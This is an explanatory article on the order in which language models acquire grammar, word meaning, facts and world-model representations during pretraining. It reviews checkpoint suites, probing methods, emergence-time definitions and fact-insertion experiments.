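# Why language models learn facts and world models later than grammar during pretraining

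## What a checkpoint is and how its knowledge is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, or a hidden piece, in a very large body of writing. Models usually master grammar early in this stage, while their recall of facts (the capital of France, the birthplace of a poet) and their internal representations of places, dates and people keep developing for much longer. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) concluded that models acquire syntax fairly robustly early in pretraining, and that they also learn facts, but unreliably. To track what a model has learned, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same tests.

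### How pretraining works

Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Chang and Bergen, "This is preposterous!" becomes six tokens, because "preposterous" is split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A model's vocabulary usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learns.

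Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100 of them, and each layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information between positions, so the vector at one word reflects the words around it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors inside the network are called its activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Autoregressive models use these probabilities to predict the next token, and masked models such as BERT use them to fill in tokens hidden during training.

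The prediction loss measures how badly the model guessed. For an autoregressive model and a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula separates grammar from fact. In "The capital of France is Paris", an equally bad guess costs the same at "is" as at "Paris".

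At each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter (the adjustable numbers in the network) would affect the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate scales the shift. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical research-scale run of 143,000 steps, with 2,097,152 tokens per batch and about 300 billion tokens in total. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the learning rate in these runs rises during a warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve, so a passage that appears near the end moves the parameters less than it would have in the middle, other things being equal. The learning rate also varies with model size, from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.00012 for the largest, so comparing small and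 large models at the same step doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Checkpoints and the open suites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model as it was at that moment, or resume training from there.

For years, outside researchers had access to very few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted the public checkpoints per model in the best-known model families and found one each for GPT-2 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Their own suite, Pythia, has 154 per model. It includes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The checkpoints fall at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Within each set of eight, all the models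 trained on the same text in the same order, and the release includes a tool that reconstructs every batch. This tool matters most for research on facts, because researchers can use it to look up how often a given fact had appeared in training by a given checkpoint, and when it last appeared.

Other suites followed, including *LLM360* (2023), which released two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, with checkpoints, chunks of training data and test scores matched to one another at more than 360 points in training. It also published the running averages kept by the training algorithm, where there were any, so that others could continue the runs. *Crystal* (2024), a later paper from the same project, argued that without released checkpoints, only groups that can pay for pretraining can study how it unfolds.

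The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the OLMo family on the same principle. It released the training corpus, Dolma, with *OLMo* (2024), arguing that researchers need to see the data to work out how it shapes a model's abilities. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) added thousands of intermediate checkpoints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every checkpoint of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly twenty times as many as Pythia. Researchers who have both the checkpoints and the data can also intervene in training. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes how a team at the Korean university KAIST restarted OLMo from early, middle and late checkpoints, inserted new information into the batches while leaving the rest of each batch unchanged, and recorded the model's response.

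Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents the newest suite, which has five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Ai2 built it partly because Pythia is dated. Even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent instead of full attention, so timings from Pythia may not apply to it.

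### Four kinds of knowledge

Consider the sentence "The trains that leave Paris, the capital of France, carry passengers south to Lyon."

Syntactic knowledge makes "carry" more probable than "carries" because the subject is the plural "trains", even though the singular "France" is closer to the verb. Semantic knowledge concerns what words mean and how they fit together, for example that trains carry passengers and not the reverse. Factual knowledge makes "France" probable after "Paris, the capital of". A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, here (France, capital, Paris). Factual recall means producing the object from the model's parameters when the prompt doesn't contain it.

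The word "south" involves a fourth kind of knowledge. A model might have stored "Lyon is south of Paris" as a separate fact, or it might represent French cities roughly where they lie on a map, so that the direction between any two follows from their positions. Here, "world model" means internal structure of the second sort, which mirrors features of the world such as coordinates, dates, or the attributes and states of entities. It need not simulate cause and effect. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) likewise describe the maps they found as ingredients of a world model, not a causal model in their own right.

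The borders between these categories are partly conventional. Chang and Bergen classify "a robin is a bird" as semantics, but another survey could reasonably call it a fact. The border between facts and world models matters more, because a model could correctly answer "south" from either a stored sentence or an internal map, and researchers have to look inside the network to tell which.

Researchers understand in outline how a model recalls a fact. Most names span several tokens. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of a large set of place and personal names did so under Pythia's tokenizer. Attention in the early layers therefore has to gather the pieces of the name into the vector at its last token, which Gurnee and Tegmark, following earlier work, call "detokenizing". Feed-forward layers then act roughly as a lookup table, adding to this vector the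 attributes that training has tied to the name. For "France" these might include the capital, the language and the continent, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Attention in later layers carries the requested attribute to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and feed-forward layers involved form a recall circuit, whose parts may appear at different times in training.

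### Log probability and accuracy

The finest-grained behavioural measure is the log probability of the answer. An answer $a$ may span several tokens, so one adds up the logarithms for each token, given the prompt $q$ and the part of the answer already written:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Addis" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of Ethiopia is", and then gives "Ababa" a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and a log probability of −1.71.

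Accuracy is a coarser measure than log probability. The experimenter prompts the model for answers and calculates the share that are correct. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints on 91 small tasks by exact match, including 184 items that ask for a country's capital and 198 that ask for its currency. A model can improve a great deal before its accuracy rises. If the probability of the right capital climbs from 0.001 to 0.05 while a wrong city stays at 0.10, the log probability of the right capital rises by almost 4, but the most probable answer is still wrong.

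Grammar can appear to be learned earlier than facts partly because the two are tested differently. Standard grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". The model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. On an exact-match test of capital cities, guessing scores almost zero because the model must pick the answer from its whole vocabulary.

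### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, while the model itself stays fixed. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through models of the Llama-2 family and saved the activation at the last token of each name. For one layer this gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each of the $n$ places and a column for each dimension of the activation. A second matrix $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is the set of weights

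$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

and its predictions are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, so that the probe cannot fit its training places too closely. The score comes from places that the probe did not train on, usually as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for.

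Such a score means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. One baseline is the score of a probe on an untrained network. The network's random weights contain no learned knowledge of the world, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which word goes with which label. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on randomly initialized models did clearly better than always guessing the most common label, mostly by reading word identity, though far worse than probes on the trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) obtained above-chance sentiment predictions from a fully random BERT, and recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis on a randomized network. A study of checkpoints can easily make this comparison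 when the suite includes step 0, as Pythia does.

As another baseline, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave every word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn those labels. A linear probe scored 97.2 on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random labels. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the model. For probes that predict the coordinates of places, Barenholtz replaced the network's activations with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other in text. These predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2, so more than half of the apparent map is available without any processing by a network.

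Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in a readable form. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model may not use it. A failed probe is even harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls failure weak evidence of absence, since the property may sit at another layer or in a form that no linear probe can read. A model may therefore already have knowledge that a probe fails to find at an early checkpoint.

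### Emergence time and the meanings of "late"

To order skills by when a model learns them, researchers reduce each learning curve to one number, the emergence time. This is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a fixed score, say 50% correct. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative definition, the first checkpoint at which the model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on the task. If a skill improves steadily, its best score is its final score. The invented numbers below show how much the emergence times can differ between the two definitions.

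| Accuracy (invented) after | 10B tokens | 20B | 40B | 80B | 160B | 320B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming plurals | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Naming currencies | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, plurals emerge at 40 billion tokens and currencies at 160 billion. The order reverses on the same data if the threshold is 80% of each skill's best score. Plurals then need 0.76 and emerge at 160 billion tokens, while currencies need only 0.44 and emerge at 40 billion. A skill that levels off at a low score has a lower relative threshold, so it can appear to emerge earlier. The choice of threshold also changes the order in real models. From here on, emergence time means the point at which a skill reaches the fixed score, unless otherwise noted.

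"Late" can mean that a score starts to rise above its floor at a later checkpoint, or that it rises more slowly from the same starting point. The currencies in the table are late only in the second sense, since they are slightly ahead at 20 billion tokens. A later start suggests that some other mechanism had to form first. A slower rise may just mean that the skill consists of many separate items, because the average still climbs gradually if the model learns each currency suddenly but at a different time.

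A representation can also keep changing after its probe accuracy levels off. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B to tell sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly moved, but the amount of noise needed to break the probe kept changing, which looked like continued reorganization inside the model. Much of this change was an effect of scale. Activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise disturbs them less, and the later trend flattened after correcting for this. Comparisons within a layer avoid this problem, and there noise tolerance differed even where accuracy did not. After further training on three matched sets of text, the probes' peak accuracy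 was always 0.74 or 0.75, while the average noise they tolerated ranged from 5.6 to 7.4.

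## The order in which grammar, meaning and facts appear

### Early studies of masked models

The first detailed evidence about the order came from masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a BERT-family model, for one million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. The model went through 205 gigabytes of text, or about 46 billion tokens, nearly three times. The team then ran five published sets of tests on every checkpoint.

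Two of the sets cover grammar. In one, a linear probe uses the vector at each word to predict the word's part of speech or its grammatical link to another word. The other uses no probe and tests whether the model scores "These casseroles disgust Kayla" above "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". To test facts, the researchers hid one word of a sentence, such as "screenwriter" in a sentence about the novelist Humphrey Cobb. The model was correct only if it scored the hidden word above every other word in its vocabulary. The remaining sets cover common sense and simple reasoning.

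The model learned grammar quickly, making 97% of its total improvement on the probe-based tests within the first 20% of updates. It learned subject-verb agreement and irregular verb forms about as fast or faster, although some other constructions took longer. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score, and its scores were less stable. It hardly learned some biographical facts at all, and it never did better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. In a pilot run, the loss had begun to flatten by step 50,000, so the model kept acquiring facts long after its average prediction error had stopped falling fast. Liu, Wang and colleagues found broadly the same order in models trained on other kinds and amounts of text, though the speed and final scores differed.

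The measure compared each score with the model's own best score on the same test. A score that rises slowly until the end of training counts as late on this measure, no matter when it began to rise. If accuracy grew in a straight line from zero, it would reach 97% of its maximum after 97% of the run. The result therefore shows that the model took longer to finish learning facts, but not whether it started learning them later.

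The test formats also favour grammar. One commonsense set partly controls for this because it uses the same scoring method as the agreement tests, with pairs such as "Money can be used for buying cars" and "Money can be used for buying stars". Progress on that set was still slower and less steady than on grammar, so the format can't be the whole reason for the gap between grammar and common sense. The study has no equivalent control for facts.

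In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) also followed RoBERTa, but trained it on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles, with hundreds of passes through the text. Probes for parts of speech, phrase types and sentence structure neared their best scores after 30 to 60 passes, about a tenth of the roughly 450 it took to reach the best overall checkpoint. Probes that labelled semantic roles (who did what to whom) and names (as people, places, organizations and so on) went on improving.

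Labelling names draws on both linguistic and factual knowledge, since it helps to know that Lyon is a city. Liu, Wang and colleagues included a version of this task among their linguistic tests, and their model learned it about as quickly as the others. The two runs used very different amounts of text, and a name that is rare in a small collection may be common in a large one, so the disagreement may come from the data.

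A year earlier, in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) had instead concluded that the model develops syntactic and semantic knowledge simultaneously. They trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose layers all share one set of parameters, for a million steps on 16 gigabytes of text. They used two probes for syntax (parts of speech and phrase types) and two for semantics (semantic roles and coreference, meaning which expressions refer to the same thing). Scores on all four probes rose together. They reported that their results carried over to BERT and to ELECTRA, which is trained on a different task.

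This disagreement is narrower than it looks. The syntactic scores stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, while the score for semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 and then fell slightly, so semantic roles may have taken a little longer to learn. Both semantic tasks also test relations between words in a sentence, which are closely tied to grammar, rather than the meanings of individual words or knowledge of the world.

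Chiang and colleagues' results on facts are closer to those of the other studies. Every 50,000 steps, they tested the model on seven relations by asking it to complete sentences such as "The native language of [X] is [Y]". Its knowledge grew during pretraining, but unevenly. Scores on some relations barely changed while others rose and fell, and the last checkpoint did not always have the highest score.

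The same study also tested every kind of word in the same way, which avoids the problem of different test formats. It measured how well ALBERT could recover each word of a sentence from its output vectors, and sorted the results by part of speech. ALBERT learned to recover determiners and prepositions first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns, which most facts depend on. The order was similar when the word was hidden and ALBERT had to predict it, but learning was slower and less accurate. However, there are far more proper nouns than prepositions, and each one is much rarer, so this result doesn't separate the difficulty of facts from the rarity of the words in them.

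### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Later work studied autoregressive models and a wider range of skills. In the 2026 study with 91 small tasks, Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed that models acquire skills during pretraining in a stable order, with simple skills before the skills that combine them, and that this order is largely the same in different models. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

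Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple. They include copying a string, changing the case of a letter, forming plurals and gerunds, translating single words, naming capitals and currencies, arithmetic, logic, and questions about a short passage. The other 38 chain simple operations together, such as forming a gerund and capitalizing it, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering the first trillion tokens of training or, for the Pythia models, the whole of their shorter runs.

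Copying and simple pronoun questions came first in all the models. Changing the case of letters followed, then plurals and gerunds, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. A long tail of harder and composite tasks came last.

The category that Liu, Sun and colleagues call world knowledge covers only capitals and currencies. They place it after copying, simple string operations and logic, and before arithmetic with several steps. Its order relative to logic is uncertain because each basic logic task has only 12 true-or-false items. They are less explicit about where it falls relative to morphology and translation. Knowledge-dependent tasks as a group came after plurals and gerunds, so recall of capitals and currencies probably did too, at around the same stage as translation, though they don't rank it directly against translation in the text.

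To measure how similar the order was in two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between two sets of ranks, which is 1 when the orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. With the threshold for emergence set at 80% correct, the average over 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The values ranged from 0.64, for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia model, to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 for two LLM360 models with very different training data, Amber (mostly natural language) and Crystal (much more code).

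Some of this agreement may arise because all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, so the rankings of two models that fail at the same hard tasks count as agreeing on them. The remaining agreement is still hard to explain by chance, and it holds across model families trained on different data, so the order isn't peculiar to one training run.

However, the result depends heavily on the definition of emergence time. Liu, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison for 36 pairs of models, using four definitions.

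| Emergence time is the first checkpoint with | Mean $\rho$ | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% correct, held for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the correlation was 0.72 when the threshold for both was half of the answers right. It fell to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no relation, when the threshold was half of each model's own best score. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to relative thresholds being low for weak models, which is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds when comparing models. The two models therefore share the order in which skills reach a fixed level, but much less of the order in which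 skills approach their final level. The RoBERTa result for grammar and facts was about how skills approach their final level.

The claim about combined skills holds less often. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its components (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion). The count of 54 is lenient because it includes ties, where the composite passes the threshold at the same checkpoint as its components, and ties are likely with about 20 checkpoints.

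All three strong inversions involve picking out a first letter, which may be because the supposedly simple version of that task is harder than the composites. The simple version can involve finding the first letter of a phrase like "the cat went up the tree", while the composites start from a single word. The researchers also decided which tasks counted as components when they designed the set, and they don't claim that the models break the tasks down in the same way.

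The hypothesis also covers what happens inside the models. For each task, the team averaged the activations at the end of prompts that the model had answered correctly, giving what is known as a function vector. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors and using none of the composite's own scores. The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points.

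These figures are less impressive than they seem. The $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape scores well even if it is too high or too low throughout. Many of the composites also closely resemble each other. The prediction for translating French into English in capitals was almost perfect ($R^2$ of 0.99), but the tasks used to predict it included the same translation in lower case. When the researchers allowed only simple tasks as predictors, the average error rose in every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points. The method shows that related tasks develop together, but it doesn't explain why one group of tasks comes before another.

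The study doesn't test sentence grammar, such as agreement or word order, so plurals and gerunds have to stand in for it. Its checkpoints are also tens of billions of tokens apart, and a model can learn a lot of grammar before the first one.

### Moral words before syntax

Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes of OLMo-2 1B were discussed in the previous section, used much closer checkpoints and found an order that contradicts the usual one. The study tested the model every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, up to 76 billion tokens. Besides the pairs with a single moral word, it used three other sets of paired sentences. The emergence time, or onset, was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

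| Probe | Words or order that differ | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | She **betrayed** / **greeted** the woman | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | **excellent** / **terrible** food | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral meaning | lied to **protect** / **humiliate** her brother | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | handed **the finished** / **finished the** report | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

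In the compositional pairs, the action stays the same and the moral difference depends on how the words combine. For example, lying to protect someone is morally different from lying to humiliate them, although "protect" and "humiliate" are both fairly mild words.

Meaning comes before grammar on these probes, but this may be because the words alone are more useful for the meaning probes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees which words a sentence contains but not their order, and uses no language model. Across all four probes, the higher this accuracy, the earlier the probe succeeds. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and doesn't use the onsets as evidence that one kind of knowledge forms before another.

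The evidence for compositional meaning is better. The study trained a probe on three types of sentence construction and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished model this probe scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that used only the words, so the model represents something about the moral meaning of the whole sentence. Accuracy on this stricter test passed 0.70 by step 3,000, which was 2,000 steps earlier than on the ordinary test. The onset on the ordinary test also varied between steps 4,000 and 7,000, depending on how the sentences were divided between training and testing. The onset for syntax comes from a single division, so a gap of 1,000 steps between compositional meaning and syntax is too small to mean much.

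The way in which the probes read the sentences may have delayed syntax in particular. At each layer, the experiment averaged the activations $h_i$ over all $n$ tokens of the sentence,

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

and the probe saw only $\bar{h}$. "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report" contain the same words. When these words enter the network, the two averages are identical, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A difference can arise only once attention has changed some of the vectors in response to the order. In an autoregressive model it can't affect the words before the error, which are the same in both sentences and dilute the average further. Swapping "greeted" for "betrayed", by contrast, changes the average from the start.

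Reblitz-Richardson raises averaging as a possible reason why the syntax and compositional probes both level off near 0.77, but didn't test it. A low ceiling would also delay the measured onset. Suppose, as an illustration, that two curves start at 0.5 and approach their ceilings exponentially at the same rate, with a time constant of $T$ steps. The time at which a curve with ceiling $c$ reaches 0.70 is

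$$t = -T \ln\left(1 - \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{c - 0.50}\right)$$

This gives $0.57T$ for a ceiling of 0.96 and $1.31T$ for a ceiling of 0.774, the score for syntax at step 36,000. The lower ceiling alone would make syntax appear 2.3 times later, even if the model learned both properties equally fast. The measured onsets differ by a factor of six, so something else must contribute, such as a slower rise, which could be another effect of averaging or a real feature of the model.

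Averaging is therefore probably part of the explanation, but nobody yet knows how large a part. In the RoBERTa and ALBERT studies, which probed the vectors of particular words, the models learned syntax quickly. This is consistent with averaging having an effect, but those studies used different models and tests. To check directly, researchers could run the same syntax pairs through the same checkpoints and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, or they could probe the vector at the misplaced word.

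Even if syntax does come last among these four properties, it still comes early in pretraining. Step 6,000 corresponds to about 13 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 2.2 trillion that the finished model was trained on. The study is a counterexample to the idea that models learn grammar before word meaning, but it didn't test factual recall, so it doesn't show whether they learn grammar before facts.

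### Fragility and the size of activations

Reblitz-Richardson uses the term fragility for the noise test mentioned earlier, which finds how much random noise it takes to break a trained probe. For layer $\ell$, with probe $f_\ell$ and activations $h_\ell$, the critical noise is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

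where $A$ is the accuracy of the probe and $S$ is a short list of noise levels, from 0.1 to 10 in the basic version and up to 100 in an extended one. A representation is fragile if $\sigma_\ell^*$ is low. It can tolerate more noise if the two kinds of sentence lie far apart, or if many directions in the activations carry the same information, and the measure can't tell these two causes apart.

The size of the activations also affects how much noise a layer tolerates. Activations typically have a magnitude of about 0.13 in early layers and 1.0 in late ones, so noise of 0.3 is more than twice the signal in an early layer but less than a third of the signal in a late one. At step 36,000, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same magnitude, the ratio stayed around 2 throughout training.

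Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units, but in rescaled units it rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. These fragility measurements are therefore little evidence that the representation kept consolidating after the probe could decode it.

The correction also affects the comparison of models trained further on three different sets of text. The model trained on short moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" was the most fragile both before and after rescaling, but rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference between it and the model trained on fables and fairy tales was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

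### Style and facts in continued pretraining

Another kind of experiment compares how fast a model learns the style of a subject with how fast it learns the content. For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight finished Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a further 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. This is called continued pretraining because the model goes back to predicting the next token. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and merged each checkpoint with the original model so that it could still hold a conversation.

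They tested knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. For the quality of free-text answers, another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the original model. To compare the speed of the two, they fitted a curve of the form

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)(1 - e^{-x/\tau})$$

to each set of scores, where $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ the starting score and $A$ the level that the curve approaches. The curve completes 90% of its total gain after $\tau \ln 10$ tokens. For the judge's preferences, the median was 1.7 billion tokens, and for the multiple-choice questions it was 3.5 billion. A count of how far the models' choice of words had shifted, which needs no judge, gave 1.9 billion.

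Separate ratings help show what the judge was rewarding. In the Qwen2.5 models, helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose early and levelled off, while factuality kept rising until the end of training, most clearly in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the ratings changed much less in the newer Qwen3 models, so the evidence for this pattern comes mostly from Qwen2.5.

The difference in speed is uncertain too. Only six models had clear enough curves for both measures, and preferences settled first in five of them. With so few models, the difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance ($p = 0.06$). Doll and colleagues describe it as a tendency rather than a precise speed-up.

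This evidence covers only continued pretraining. The Qwen models already knew German grammar and a good deal of medicine, and they quickly picked up a way of writing, whereas a model that starts from random parameters has to learn the language itself. The measure is also relative, like the one in the RoBERTa study, because it marks when each curve completes 90% of its own gain. Still, the result shows that a model can begin to sound knowledgeable in a subject before its answers have improved to the same degree.

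### How firm the order is

The best-supported finding is that models finish learning common grammatical patterns before they finish learning facts. The RoBERTa study shows this most directly, and the stable ranking of skills in autoregressive models is consistent with it. The order of grammar and word meaning is much less settled. It changes with the choice of sentences and how a probe reads them, and results so far include syntax first, both together, and syntax last.

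Facts are also too varied to have a single place in the sequence. Capitals and currencies are among the facts that texts mention most often, so models probably learn them earlier than most other facts. RoBERTa had hardly learned some biographical facts after a million steps, but it also took much longer to learn some grammatical constructions than simple agreement. A model may well learn the capital of France before it masters a rare construction. Learning grammar before facts is a tendency across many items, and its strength depends on which facts and constructions researchers choose and what score they count as learned.

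## How one fact is learned and forgotten between exposures

A score averaged over many facts doesn't show how a model learns any one of them. The birthplace of a minor poet might appear in one batch and then not again for thousands of steps, while the model trains on unrelated text. To measure what happens to single facts during such gaps, Chang, Park and colleagues at KAIST inserted new facts into OLMo's training data (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024). Each exposure to a fact made the right answer more probable, but the model lost part of this gain before the next exposure.

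### Inserting invented facts

The facts had to be new to the model, so the team had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist. One describes the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, which opened embassies on two of Jupiter's moons. Each passage came with 15 test items, for 1,800 in total. An item is a sentence without its last few words, and the score is the log probability the model gives to those words.

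A third of the items test memorization, using sentences copied from the passage. Another third test rewording, using sentences that express the same facts differently but end in the same words. In one example of each type, the sentence describes political reform on Mars and ends in "Zorgon's leadership", and the model has to supply those two words. The rest test composition and are meant to require information from several sentences. One is about which moon of Mars a diplomatic initiative involved, which takes two sentences to work out, but another only rewords one sentence about Martian democracy.

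The team restarted models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They also restored the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, so that training continued much as before. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. An inserted passage took up the beginning of one sequence and pushed the same number of tokens off its end.

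Forty of the passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times verbatim, 100 steps apart, and the last forty appeared at the same intervals but in a different paraphrase each time. The insertions stopped after 1,000 steps, and the models trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text. This text was the same in every condition, so it can't explain differences between conditions.

### Effectivity and retainability

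Let $\ell(q;\theta_t)$ be the log probability of the missing words in item $q$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters just before step $t$. If the model trains on the passage for the $i$-th time at step $t_i$, this log probability doesn't peak at once. Chang and colleagues therefore look for its highest value in the next 50 steps and call that point the local acquisition maximum:

$$t_{\text{LAM}}(q,i) = \arg\max_{t_i < t \le t_i + 50} \ell(q;\theta_t)$$

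The delay comes from momentum. OLMo's optimizer, AdamW, doesn't follow the gradient $g_t$ of the current batch alone, but a running average of recent gradients:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

AdamW also rescales the change to each parameter, which this formula leaves out. A gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first update, 0.09 in the next, then 0.081, and so on. By the tenth update, 65% of its total weight has gone into the parameters, and by the fiftieth, more than 99%. The log probability can keep rising while these delayed contributions outweigh the disturbance from other text.

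In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) observed the same delay in a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They inserted whole batches of ordinary text, and the loss on each batch reached its minimum about 25 steps after the model had trained on it. They also suspect that momentum causes the delay. If the momentum setting is 0.9, a gradient has contributed 93% of its total weight after 25 steps.

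Effectivity is the gain in log probability from one exposure:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{LAM}}(q,i)}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

Retainability is the share of the total gain that is left $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. If there were $N$ exposures, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the moment just before the first one, then

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{LAM}}(q,N)+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{pre}}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{LAM}}(q,N)}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{pre}}})}$$

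Suppose the log probability is −8 before the first exposure, −5 at the last peak and −7 some time later. The model has kept 1 of the 3 units it gained, so retainability is 0.33. Retainability is 1 at the peak and 0 once the whole gain is lost. If an item hardly improved, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large, so the team excluded outliers.

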